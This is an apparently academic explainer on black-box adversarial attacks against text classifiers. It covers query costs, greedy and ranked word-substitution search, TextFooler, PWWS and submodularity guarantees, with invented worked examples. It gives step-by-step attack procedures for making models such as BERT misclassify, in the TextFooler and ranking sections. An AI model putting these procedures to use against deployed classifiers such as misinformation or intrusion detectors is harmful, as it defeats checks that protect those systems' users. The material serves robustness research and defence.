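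Failed attacks also cause confusion, because they often use the most queries. Suppose two methods each attack 100 texts and give up on a text after 1,000 queries. Method A succeeds on 80 texts with an average of 100 queries, and method B succeeds on 50 with an average of 60. When failed attacks are included, A averages 280 queries per text and B averages 530, even though B uses fewer queries when it succeeds.

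| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over successes | 100 | 60 |
| Average over all texts | 280 | 530 |
| Queries per adversarial example found | 350 | 1,060 |

Method B looks better if the average covers only successes, perhaps because it succeeds only on the easy texts. Counting failed attempts, however, it uses three times as many queries as method A for each adversarial example. Li and Yang average over all texts, which avoids this problem but still understates the number of queries per success. TextFooler lowered their classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 87.8% to 13.6%, so it produced a new error on about 74% of the reviews. It averaged 1,134 queries per review, or roughly 1,530 for each adversarial example.

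Comparisons with earlier methods need the same care. Li and Yang report that their additions to existing attacks reduce the number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30. The largest reductions are for a genetic algorithm, which makes new texts from the best ones found so far. Its average on IMDB fell from 6,493 queries to 212, but they took the first figure from another group's paper and measured only the second themselves. They ran the greedy search both with and without their additions, and the number of queries fell from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB and by a little less than half on the other two datasets.

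The 404 is also an average over 1,000 reviews attacked one after another. Most of the saving comes from using the replies to earlier attacks to predict which words matter, which alone brought the average down to 430. The first review has no earlier replies to draw on, so someone attacking a single text would save much less.

Reporting the success rate at several query budgets avoids some of these problems, since every method gets the same number of queries and failures lower its success rate. Yoo and colleagues did this for budgets of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review. The method with the highest success rate varied with the budget, which a single average would not show.

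### Costs for defenders

Developers who search for errors in their own model pay for computing time instead of a listed price, but they need far more examples than most attackers. Attacking each of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB training set once, at 1,134 queries per review, takes 28 million queries. That is about four hours at 2,000 queries a second, about the speed Xu and colleagues reached with BERT on one processor. Yelp's training set has 560,000 reviews, and at the 827 queries per review that Li and Yang measured, one pass at the same speed takes 2.7 days. Repeating it ten times to keep up with changes to the model would take almost four weeks.

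A search that used ten times as many queries would take nine months instead of those four weeks, so Yoo and colleagues suggest that a faster search may be worth a lower success rate. At the same 2,000 queries a second, trying every combination of up to three changes in 25,000 reviews of 200 words each would take more than 500 years.

Companies that build products on another company's model pay the listed price for every test, and they may be unable to train the model on the adversarial examples they find. OpenAI, for example, no longer lets new users fine-tune its models (train them further on their own examples). Companies that can't fine-tune a model can still use adversarial examples to decide which of its answers need a second check.

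## How greedy search builds an adversarial example

Exhaustive search needs 1,159,200 queries to test every way of making up to three changes to a 20-word text. Greedy search needs far fewer because, after each change, it considers only texts that include that change. Both main forms of greedy search need access to the model's scores.

### Full greedy search

Full greedy search compares every permitted change before it makes one:

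1. Replace each unchanged word in turn with each of its permitted substitutes. This gives a list of texts that differ from the current text by one word.
2. Query the model with every text on the list and keep the one with the highest score, meaning the lowest probability for the correct label.
3. Stop if the model labels that text wrongly. Otherwise go back to the first step with the new text, and give up when no permitted change remains.

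A two-label classifier rates the invented review "a superb and moving little film" as positive with a probability of 0.95. The search may change four of the words, and each has three substitutes. The table gives the probability of "positive" after each single change to the original review. It also gives the probability after deleting each word, which full greedy search doesn't use but a faster method does.

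| Word | Word deleted | Word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.70 | grand 0.74, terrific 0.80, splendid 0.88 |
| moving | 0.82 | affecting 0.85, stirring 0.88, touching 0.93 |
| film | 0.93 | picture 0.92, feature 0.93, movie 0.95 |
| little | 0.94 | small 0.91, short 0.93, tiny 0.94 |

In the first round, the search tries all 12 replacements. "Grand" lowers the probability most, to 0.74, so the text becomes "a grand and moving little film", which the model still classifies as positive. In the second round, the search tries the nine replacements for the remaining three words. "Affecting" lowers the probability most, to 0.46. The model now classifies "a grand and affecting little film" as negative, although a reader would still take it as praise. Including one query for the original review, the search has used $1 + 12 + 9 = 22$ queries, while the review has $4^4 - 1 = 255$ variants.

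In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode for this method, the search keeps the best text from each round even when it is no better than the previous one. The search can therefore continue when no single change helps, but it may also accumulate changes that contribute nothing.

### Ranking the words first

Full greedy search uses many of its queries on words like "little" and "film", which hardly affect the answer. Word importance ranking avoids most of these queries by first finding which words matter. Morris and colleagues categorized eleven greedy attacks by their components, and eight of them rank words this way.

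The simplest version of the search ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label, as TextFooler does. Starting with the top-ranked word, it queries the model with every permitted substitute, keeps the best one, and moves to the next word until the label flips or the list ends.

For the invented review, deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.25, "moving" by 0.13, "film" by 0.02 and "little" by 0.01. The search starts with "superb", tries its three substitutes and keeps "grand". It then tries the three substitutes for "moving" in the new text. "Affecting" flips the label, so the search stops without trying substitutes for "film" or "little". It uses 11 queries in total: one for the original text, four for the ranking and three for each of the two replaced words.

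Both methods find the same adversarial example here, but their results can differ. If a substitute for "little" did more damage than any substitute for "superb", full greedy search would choose it first. A search that ranks words by the effect of deleting them would still change "superb" first.

Ranking also restricts the kinds of change an attack can make. TextAttack's source code allows ranking only for attacks that replace or delete words, because a ranking of the words already in the text cannot include an inserted word.

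### How the number of queries grows

With $W$ changeable words and $T$ substitutes for each, full greedy search uses $WT$ queries in the first round. One word has then changed, so it uses $(W-1)T$ in the second round, $(W-2)T$ in the third, and so on. If the search stops after $k$ changes, the total without the single query for the original text is

$$Q_{\text{full}} = T\big[W + (W-1) + \dots + (W-k+1)\big] = T\left(kW - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right)$$

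In the worst case the search changes every word, so $k = W$ and the total is $TW(W+1)/2$. For long texts the $W^2$ term dominates, so the total is $O(W^2T)$, a notation that drops constant factors and smaller terms.

With ranking, the search uses $W$ queries to order the words and then $T$ queries for each word it tries:

$$Q_{\text{rank}} = W + kT$$

Here $k$ also counts words whose substitutes don't help. In the worst case the search tries every word, for a total of $W + WT$, which is $O(WT)$.

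The table compares both methods with exhaustive search, again with ten substitutes per word.

| | Full greedy | Ranking by deletion | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, three changes | 570 | 50 | 1,159,200 |
| 20 words, every word changed | 2,100 | 220 | 6.7 × 10^20 |
| 200 words, three changes | 5,970 | 230 | 1.3 billion |
| 200 words, every word changed | 201,000 | 2,200 | 1.9 × 10^208 |

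If three changes are enough, the number of queries in full greedy search grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It grows quadratically when longer texts also need more changes. At \$0.0001 per query, making three changes to the 200-word text would cost 60 cents with full greedy search and about two cents with ranking, compared with \$131,500 for exhaustive search. In exchange, full greedy search leaves 1,158,630 of the 20-word text's candidates untested.

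Ranking can also use more queries than it saves, because it needs one for every word, even if the constraints leave most words without a substitute. When Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of short sentence pairs under strict constraints, full greedy search used an average of seven queries, while ranking by deletion used 22.

### Deletion, unknown words and PWWS

The importance of a word depends on how the search measures it. For deletion, the basic formula is

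$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. Jin and colleagues use this formula in TextFooler, with an extra term for deletions that flip the label by themselves. In that case they also add the rise in the probability of the new label. With two labels this never changes the order, because a deletion that flips the label always lowers the correct label's probability further than one that doesn't. With more labels it can. Suppose that deleting one word leaves the correct label at 0.45 and still ahead, while deleting another leaves it at 0.47, behind a wrong label at 0.50. The first word has the larger fall, but the extra term puts the second word first.

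Deletion needs only ordinary text, so it works with any interface that returns scores. However, it tests the model on broken sentences such as "a and moving little film". Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) object in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* that confidence may then fall because the text is unnatural rather than because the word is missing.

Another method keeps the word's place in the sentence but fills it with a special token that some models use for any word outside their vocabulary. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) used this unknown-word token in DeepWordBug, an attack that ranks the words and then misspells the most important ones. The ranking suits this attack because a classifier with a fixed word list treats "herat" as an unknown word, so the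 ranking query has already measured the effect of misspelling "heart". The ranking is a rougher guide for an attack that uses synonyms, because the new word is in the model's vocabulary and may affect the output quite differently. Roth and colleagues note that some later attacks put in a mask token, which marks a gap for a language model to fill.

DeepWordBug can also score a word by comparing the model's outputs on parts of the text. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it compares the output for "This is definitely my favorite" with the output for "This is definitely my". It can also work from the end of the text, comparing "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network processes text in order, so it can produce all the scores of the first kind in one pass. An attacker with black-box access can't see those intermediate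 outputs and needs a separate query for each part.

Deletion and unknown-word tokens both measure how much the model relies on a word, but an attacker needs to know how much a synonym could change. The two can come apart. A model may rely heavily on "superb" and treat all of its permitted synonyms as equally positive. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore combine both measurements in a method known as PWWS. They score word $i$ as

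$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The saliency $S_i$ is how much the correct label's probability falls when the unknown-word token replaces the word. $\Delta P_i^*$ is how much that probability falls when the best substitute replaces the word. The fraction turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose that replacing a word with the unknown-word token has the same effect on the invented review as deleting it. The weights are then 0.288 for "superb", 0.256 for "moving", 0.229 for "film" and 0.227 for "little". The best substitutes for these words lower the probability by 0.21, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding drop gives 0.061, 0.026, 0.007 and 0.009, so "little" moves ahead of "film". The weights barely affect this order because the exponential function compresses small differences in saliency.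 The saliency of "superb" is 25 times that of "little", but its weight is only 1.27 times as large. In practice, PWWS ranks words mainly by how much their best substitutes lower the probability.

To calculate the ranking, PWWS must query every substitute of every word, whether or not the search reaches that word. For the invented review, this takes $1 + 4 + 12 = 17$ queries before the first change, compared with five for deletion. For the 20-word text, PWWS always needs about 220 queries, while the simpler rankings need that many only in the worst case.

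After ranking the words, the original PWWS makes each replacement with the substitute that scored best in the original text. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested uses PWWS only to order the words and chooses each substitute again in the current text. TextAttack's code also multiplies the weight by the new text's whole score, whereas the original formula uses the change in score. This can reorder words with similar values, so results for "PWWS" from different papers may come from slightly different methods.

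### How much the order matters

Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words, using the same substitutes. Replacing words in reading order reduced the accuracy of a small convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews from 86.6% to 10.0%. Ordering them by saliency alone reduced it to 9.6%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5%. The methods differed most in how many words they replaced, with 3.8% for PWWS, 14.4% for saliency alone and 15.1% for reading order. Against an LSTM, however, all three replaced between 3.4% and 4.7% of the words, so this advantage depends on the attacked model.

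Jin and colleagues compared deletion ranking with a random choice of words, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% after the random version and 11.5% after the ranked one. On news articles, it was 80.8% and 12.5%. Part of the gap arises because the share of changed words was fixed. A search that may continue through the whole text will eventually reach the important words in any order, so a good order mainly lets it finish with fewer changes. For example, with thesaurus synonyms on Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues found almost no difference in success between random order and deletion ranking.

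### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler combines deletion ranking with a strict choice of substitutes. It ranks all the words before removing very common ones, such as "the" and "when", from the list, so it also uses queries to test deleting words that it will never change. For the invented review, it would need 13 queries instead of 11 because it would also test "a" and "and".

For the word at the top of the list, TextFooler then does the following:

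1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.7 to the word. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 1 means that they point the same way.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the text and discards those that change the meaning of the whole text too much, according to a sentence-comparison model called the Universal Sentence Encoder.
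4. It queries the attacked model with the texts that are left.
5. If any of them flips the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. If no substitute lowers the probability, the word stays as it was.

TextFooler's last step differs from the general method in two useful ways. When several substitutions flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one closest in meaning to the original, rather than the one that lowers the original label's score most. If "stirring" had also flipped the label of the invented review, at 0.49, TextFooler might have chosen it over "affecting" at 0.46. It also leaves a word alone when changing it doesn't help, so it makes fewer useless changes. In their substitution step, Maheshwary and colleagues instead stop at the first substitute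 that flips the label. This avoids the remaining queries for that word, but they can't pick the best of several successes.

In one example, TextFooler started with a negative review that described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" as "totally estranged from reality". It changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM relabeled the review as positive.

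The measured query counts fit the formula for ranking. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words, or eight queries per word for the short texts and five for the long ones. In the worst case, with 50 substitutes for every word, a 215-word review could take almost 11,000 queries. The average for IMDB reviews was only 1,134, because the filters remove many substitutes and most searches succeed long before they reach the end of the list. Full greedy search could take 10,750 queries on such a review in its first round alone.

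Researchers still use TextFooler as a standard test. *WADBERT* (2026) introduces a model for detecting attacks on websites and tests it with TextFooler and three other black-box attacks. TextFooler needed more queries than two of the others, BAE-R and CLARE, on one dataset and fewer on the other. Greedy ranking is also the usual baseline for methods designed to use fewer queries. In one comparison in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), greedy ranking had the highest success rate but used more queries than most of the alternatives.

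### Where the constraints enter

TextFooler applies every filter before it queries the model, and Yoo and colleagues use the same order in their pseudocode for all the searches they compare. The $T$ in the query formulas is therefore the number of substitutes left after filtering. If an attack starts with 50 neighbours for each word and the filters remove 40 of them, trying three words takes 30 queries instead of 150.

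The order of the filters also affects computing time. TextFooler checks parts of speech first because comparing them is quick, while the sentence encoder has to process a whole text for every candidate.

But strict constraints can also increase the total number of queries. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, TextFooler had more substitutes to try for each word, yet the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131 on short film reviews and from 1,134 to 884 on IMDB. The check had been blocking some of the most damaging substitutes, so without it the search needed to change fewer words.

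The texts used to rank words don't have to pass the constraints. "A and moving little film" would fail a grammar check, but the search uses it only to measure how much the deleted word matters. Even if the deletion flips the label, the search still has to find a permitted replacement for the word.

A constraint on the whole text also needs a fixed text to compare against. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler compares each new text with the original, but in their printed algorithm, the similarity check compares it with the current text, which may already contain several changes. Every step can then pass the check while the text drifts further from the original than the threshold would allow in one step.

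### Choices the search cannot take back

Greedy search changes each word at most once and never restores an earlier version, so a change that looks best at first can keep it from finding an adversarial example. Suppose that after "superb" is replaced with "grand", no further changes to the invented review could bring the probability below 0.55, but that "terrific", which looked worse at first with 0.80, would have reached 0.40 in combination with "stirring". The review "a terrific and stirring little film" would then be an adversarial example only two changes from the original. Both greedy methods would miss it because they had already replaced "superb" with "grand" and could not change that word again.

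A successful search may still change more words than necessary. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which changing the three highest-ranked words fails but changing only the first and third works. A search that follows the ranking never tries the first and third words without the second. It goes on to the fourth word, so any success will include the unhelpful change to the second. TextFooler avoids this only if the second change looked unhelpful when the search made it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) cites unnecessary changes as a reason to keep several partly changed texts at once.

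A simpler remedy is to restore original words after the search has found an adversarial example. The search puts back one original word at a time, queries the model again, and can keep the restored word if the label is still wrong. One pass over five changes takes five queries. This brings the example closer to the original text, but it doesn't help when the search finds no adversarial example. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses a similar step while building examples on substitute models. It first replaces words until the text is too far from the original, then restores the words whose replacements matter least.

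Another problem with ranking is that it measures every word's importance in the original text, but importance can change as words are replaced. TextAttack's code calculates the order once, before any change. In the invented review, "affecting" lowered the probability by 0.10 (from 0.95 to 0.85) when it was the only change, but by 0.28 (from 0.74 to 0.46) after "grand" had replaced "superb". When a review contains two words of praise, the classifier's probability can stay high after one is removed, but it then depends more on the other. If the two words are equally strong, deleting either one might have almost no effect, and the ranking would put both near the bottom.

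Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, show that a word's importance can change abruptly. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question to a reading-comprehension model and remeasured the importance of the remaining words each time. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important after they removed one other word. Removing even an apparently unimportant word can therefore change the ranking of the others. A synonym attack may cause smaller shifts, because replacing a word with a synonym disturbs the text less than removing it.

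The search could measure importance again after each change. For three changes to the 20-word text, this would take $20 + 19 + 18 = 57$ ranking queries and 30 for the substitutes. The total of 87 is 37 more than with a single ranking, but less than a sixth of the 570 for full greedy search. Ranking again would keep the order up to date, but it would still measure the effect of deleting a word, not replacing it. Full greedy search avoids both problems because it tests the actual replacements in the current text at every step, but it still can't undo a change.

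## When greedy search comes close to the best answer and when it misses

Greedy search cannot undo a change, so it may end with a lower score than the best permitted text. The size of this gap depends on how the changes affect one another. There is a proven limit to the gap if each change helps less after other changes than it would have helped alone. But if some changes help only in combination, greedy search can fail even when changing two words would produce an adversarial example.

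### Monotone and submodular functions

The theory treats an attack as choosing from a set $\Omega$ of all permitted substitutions for a text, such as replacing "superb" with "grand". If $S$ is the set of substitutions made so far, $f(S)$ is the score of the resulting text, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the score of the original.

The function $f$ is monotone if adding substitutions never lowers the score:

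$$f(X) \le f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \subseteq \Omega$$

It is submodular if a substitution $e$ never adds more to the score after other substitutions than it would have added before them:

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \subseteq \Omega \text{ and } e \notin Y$$

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate both properties with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. Adding a sensor never reduces the total area covered, so the area is monotone. It is also submodular, because the sensors already in place may cover part of a new sensor's disc, and having more of them can never increase the area that the new one adds.

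For the invented review "a superb and moving little film", the score does not have diminishing returns, because replacing "moving" with "affecting" raised it more after "grand" had replaced "superb" than before. Greedy search still found an adversarial example, so it can succeed without submodularity, but it then has no guarantee of coming close to the best answer.

### The guarantee under a limit on changes

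Suppose that $f$ is monotone and submodular, and that the only rule is a limit of $k$ changes. Full greedy search then achieves at least this share of the largest possible gain over the original score:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k \ge 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

The share is 75% for two changes, 70% for three and 67% for five, and it never falls below 63%.

The proof, which Dutta and colleagues credit to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978), is based on the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Because $f$ is monotone, adding every change in the best set to the current text would raise the score to at least the best possible, closing the whole gap. Because $f$ is submodular, the separate gains from these changes add up to at least their joint gain. There are at most $k$ changes, so at least one of them alone must close at least $1/k$ of the gap. Greedy search picks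 the change with the largest gain, so each round closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap.

If the best possible gain from three changes is 0.60, the first round of greedy search gains at least 0.20 and leaves a gap of at most 0.40. The second round closes at least a third of that gap, leaving at most 0.27, and the third round closes at least a third of the rest, leaving at most 0.18. Greedy search therefore gains at least 0.42 in total, or about 70% of the best possible gain.

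### One substitute per word

This proof assumes that the search can add any change from the best set to its current text, which isn't always possible in an attack on text. If the search has replaced "superb" with "grand" but the best text has "terrific" there, the search cannot also add "terrific".

A partition matroid is a rule that sorts items into groups and limits how many may be chosen from each. Here the substitutes for each word form a group, and the limit is one. *Greedy Maximization of Functions with Bounded Curvature under Partition Matroid Constraints* (Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee of 1/2 for plain greedy search on monotone submodular functions under this rule. Liu and colleagues give $1 - 1/e$, but that guarantee applies to a limit on the total number of changes. Under a matroid, Dutta and colleagues list $1 - 1/e$ only for continuous greedy, a much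 slower method that assigns each item a probability of being included.

Greedy search can lose almost half of the possible gain, as an invented example shows. One word in a text has two substitutes, P and P′, and another word has only one, Q. Alone, P raises the score by 0.31, while P′ and Q raise it by 0.30 each. The effects of P and Q overlap, so together they still raise it by only 0.31, whereas P′ and Q together raise it by 0.60. Greedy search takes P first because it raises the score by 0.01 more than the others, and Q then adds nothing, so the search ends with 52% of the best possible gain.

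Many attacks also limit the total number of changes. Dutta and colleagues use such a combination as an example of two matroids at once, for which the general guarantee is only 1/3. But with at most one substitute per word, the two rules together form a single matroid, so the 1/2 guarantee applies. A matroid requires that if one permitted set is larger than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one. Here, the larger set changes more words, so it must change at least one word that the smaller set doesn't, and adding that substitution to the smaller set breaks neither rule.

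Searches that rank the words first work through them in a fixed order. *Online Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) explains that for any fixed order, the guarantee is exactly half the best possible gain, provided that the search goes through every word. The proof starts from the best text and swaps in the greedy search's choices one word at a time, in the order the search made them. Because of diminishing returns, each swap lowers the gain by no more than the greedy search gained at that step. The last swap produces the greedy search's own text, so the total loss is at most the greedy search's total gain, and the best gain is at most twice as large.

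A random order does slightly better. Buchbinder and colleagues prove that it achieves at least 50.96% of the best value on average and construct a case in which it achieves no more than 57.6%. These guarantees don't cover a ranked search that must stop early. If the search may change only three of 20 words and the ranking puts three nearly useless words first, the search gains almost nothing.

These are worst cases. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) notes that greedy search usually does far better in practice and sometimes comes close to the optimum. One reason is that changes may interfere with one another only a little. Curvature, $c$, measures this interference. If every change keeps at least half of its separate gain after all the others are made, $c$ is at most 0.5. Greedy search is then guaranteed to reach at least $(1 - e^{-c})/c$, or 79%, of the optimum when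 only the number of changes is limited, and $1/(1+c)$, or 67%, when each word can have only one substitute. If the changes don't affect one another at all, $c$ is 0 and greedy search finds the best set.

### Changes that lower the score

The guarantees also require $f$ to be monotone, but a substitution can make the model more confident in the correct label. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee of $m/2$ under a matroid constraint, where $m$ is the fraction of a set's value that is guaranteed to remain after other items are added. If adding substitutions can reduce the value by at most a fifth, $m$ is 0.8 and greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 40% of the best possible value.

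The guarantee becomes very weak if further changes can destroy most of the value. Friedrich and colleagues construct a network problem in which greedy search may choose $d$ items and achieve only $1/d$ of the best value. An equivalent attack on text would have six possible changes, each of which raises the score by 0.10 on its own. Five together raise it by 0.50, but the sixth makes the other five useless. If a search with a limit of five changes happens to start with the sixth, it ends with a fifth of the best gain. Such cases may be rare, since greedy search found the true optimum in most of the networks that Friedrich and colleagues tested.

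### Why a good score may not be enough

Even when $f$ meets every condition, the guarantee concerns the score and not the label. Suppose that a two-label model gives the original text a score of 0.10 and that the best permitted text would score 0.70. An adversarial example therefore exists. Under a limit on changes alone, greedy search is sure to reach only

$$0.10 + 0.63 \times (0.70 - 0.10) \approx 0.48$$

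The model could still answer correctly at that score. With one substitute per word, the guaranteed score is only 0.40.

Greedy search is certain to find an error only if the best text scores above 0.73 under the 63% guarantee, or above 0.90 under the 50% guarantee. This condition is even harder to meet when the model is confident. If the original score is 0.01, the 50% guarantee ensures an error only when the best score is above 0.99.

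In principle, the guarantee could also show that no adversarial example exists. If a greedy search with a guarantee of 1/2 raised the score from 0.10 to 0.25, the best possible gain would be at most 0.30, so no permitted text could score above 0.40. However, the searcher would have to know that $f$ is monotone and submodular for the text being attacked. Without a proof about the model itself, checking this requires scoring every text in the search space, which would already reveal any adversarial example.

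### Two simplified networks

Lei and colleagues prove results of this kind for two simplified types of neural network. They define the function differently, so that $S$ is a set of words the attacker may change, not a set of particular substitutions:

$$f(S) = \max_{x' \in R(S)} C_y(x')$$

Here $R(S)$ contains the original text and every text the attacker can make by changing only words in $S$, and $C_y$ is the model's output for the label the attacker wants. The function $f$ is always monotone, because allowing changes to more words never removes an option. Its definition already enforces the rule of one substitute per word, so the only remaining constraint is the limit on the number of words. The guarantee is therefore $1 - 1/e$ if $f$ is submodular.

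Ordinary greedy search keeps the substitutes it has already chosen, so it does not compute $f(S)$, which is the maximum over all combinations of substitutes for the words in $S$. For a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word and three changes, a greedy search on $f$ would take 200 queries in the first round, 2,090 in the second and 21,780 in the third. That is 24,070 queries in total, compared with 570 for full greedy search.

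The first theorem concerns a convolutional network, which passes a set of filters over short windows of words. The network keeps each filter's highest value anywhere in the text and combines these values into an output. The theorem has the following conditions:

- The network has no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and no softmax layer, which turns outputs into probabilities.
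- The windows do not overlap.
- The activation function, which the network applies to each filter's result, never decreases as its input rises.
- None of the weights that combine the filters' highest values is negative.
- Every permitted substitute gives every filter at least as high a value as the original word does.

Filters then behave much like the sensors, because once one change has raised a filter's highest value, another change helps only if it raises that value further. The last condition is hard to meet, since a real synonym would usually raise some filters' values and lower others.

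The proof also has a gap when a word has several substitutes. Suppose a network has five filters, all at 0, and each adds 1 to the output when a word activates it. Word P has one substitute that activates filters 1, 2 and 3, and another that activates filters 4 and 5. Word X has a substitute that activates filters 1 and 2, and word Y has one that activates filter 3.

| Words the attacker may change | Best output |
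|---|---|
| P | 3 |
| P and Y | 3 |
| P and X | 4 |
| P, X and Y | 5 |

Adding Y to P gains nothing, but adding Y to P and X gains 1, so the function is not submodular even though the network meets all the conditions. Full greedy search would choose the substitute for P that activates three filters, after which X and Y add nothing. It would end with 3 out of 5, or 60%, below the 70% guarantee for three changes.

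This problem disappears when each word has only one substitute. Windows of several words cause a separate problem, because two changes in the same window may together raise a filter's output above its highest value elsewhere in the text, even if neither change does so alone. Lei and colleagues give a proof for one-word windows and treat longer windows as essentially the same, which is true only if an attacker changes a whole window at a time.

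Their second theorem concerns a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state forward from each word to the next. In this simplified version, the hidden state is a single number:

$$h_t = \phi\big(w h_{t-1} + \mathbf{m}^\top \mathbf{v}_{t-1} + b\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_{t-1}$ represents the word the network is reading. The weights $w$, $\mathbf{m}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\phi$ is the activation function. After the last step $T$, the output is $y h_T$. The function $f$ is submodular if $w$ and $y$ are positive and $\phi$ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

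For example, let $\phi$ cap its input at 1, and let $w$ and $y$ both be 1. If each of two changes alone raises the output from 0 to 0.7, both together raise it only to 1, so the second change adds 0.3. A word's best substitute in this network is the one with the highest $\mathbf{m}^\top \mathbf{v}$, whatever the other words are. Ordinary greedy search therefore makes the same choices as a search on $f$, and the 63% guarantee applies to it.

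Few practical networks meet these conditions. ReLU, a common activation function, is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs. The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked were also more complex than those in the theorems. Their convolutional network used windows of three words and kept dropout on during the attack, and their recurrent network was an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The theorems show that a neural network can have diminishing returns, but not that the classifiers people use do.

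### How greedy search misses a pair of changes

The next invented text has three possible changes, A, B and C, each to a different word. The attacker may make at most two of them, and the model's answer becomes wrong when the score reaches 0.50.

| Changes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| A | 0.12 |
| B | 0.11 |
| C | 0.30 |
| C and A | 0.32 |
| C and B | 0.31 |
| A and B | 0.60 |

Greedy search tries each of the three changes and keeps C, which has by far the highest score. It then tries adding either A or B to C, and stops with C and A, which score 0.32. It has tested five of the six permitted texts, but not the adversarial example, which combines A and B.

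A model could behave this way if A and B replace two words of praise, and either of those original words is enough to keep its answer at "positive". Applying B first raises the score by only 0.06, but applying it after A raises it by 0.48. The initial scores for A and B give no sign that they would work well together. Ranking the words by deletion might not help either.

Greedy search can still have a guarantee when $f$ is not submodular, but it may be very weak. Dutta and colleagues describe the submodularity ratio, $\gamma$, which is the sum of the separate gains from a group of changes divided by their joint gain, using the lowest value for any group at any stage. If $f$ is monotone and the number of changes is limited, greedy search achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible gain. A and B gain 0.07 and 0.06 separately but 0.55 together, so $\gamma$ is at most $0.13 / 0.55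 \approx 0.24$ and the guarantee is at most 21%. Greedy search achieves 49% here, but still finds no adversarial example.

A limit of three changes might have been enough, because the search would have added B next. If all three changes fooled the model, the attacker could then restore the original word in place of C, keeping only A and B. A strict limit on the number of changes therefore gives greedy search less room to recover from a poor first choice.

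### Tests on real texts

Liu and colleagues checked whether attacks on real texts have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. They attacked a convolutional network on 100 news articles from AG's News, a bidirectional LSTM on 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, and BERT on 100 texts from IMDB. The objective was submodular for only one of the 300 texts, which came from SST-2.

This result means that we can't rely on the 63% or 50% guarantee for ordinary texts, but it doesn't show how far the texts were from meeting the condition, because even one tiny violation breaks submodularity. In Liu and colleagues' BERT example, putting in the word "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 0.0000029 in the original text and by 0.0000048 after they had put in "cinema". The second gain is larger, so the objective isn't submodular, but both gains are far too small to affect the model's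 answer.

Another reason why so few objectives are submodular is the way classifiers calculate probabilities. A two-label model typically computes a number for each label, and the softmax layer turns the difference $d$ between them into a probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

$d$ is the number for the wrong label minus the number for the correct one. The curve is steepest at a score of 0.5. Suppose the original score is 0.05 and three changes each raise $d$ by 1, regardless of the others. The score rises to 0.13, then 0.28, then 0.51. The gains grow from 0.08 to 0.15 to 0.23, so the score isn't submodular even though the changes don't interact. Greedy search still makes the best choices here, because the change that raises the score most is always the one that raises $d$ most.

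The softmax layer explains only part of the BERT example, because the words also interacted slightly. "Get" multiplied the probability by 1.12 in the original text and by 1.18 once "cinema" was in place. At such low probabilities, the two factors would have been almost identical if each word had a fixed effect on $d$.

Since the standard guarantees rarely apply, Liu and colleagues proved one that does not require submodularity. It covers their local search, which can also undo or swap earlier changes, and which stops when no single addition, removal or swap raises the score. If at least one word has more than two substitutes, their theorem implies that

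$$f(S) \ge \frac{1}{2}\big(f(C) + \xi \lambda\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of changes at which the search stops and $C$ is the best permitted set. The submodularity index $\lambda$ is 0 for a submodular function. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the largest amount by which any two changes gain more together than separately. The factor $\xi$ comes from counting pairs of substitutions, and it grows with the number of substitutes available.

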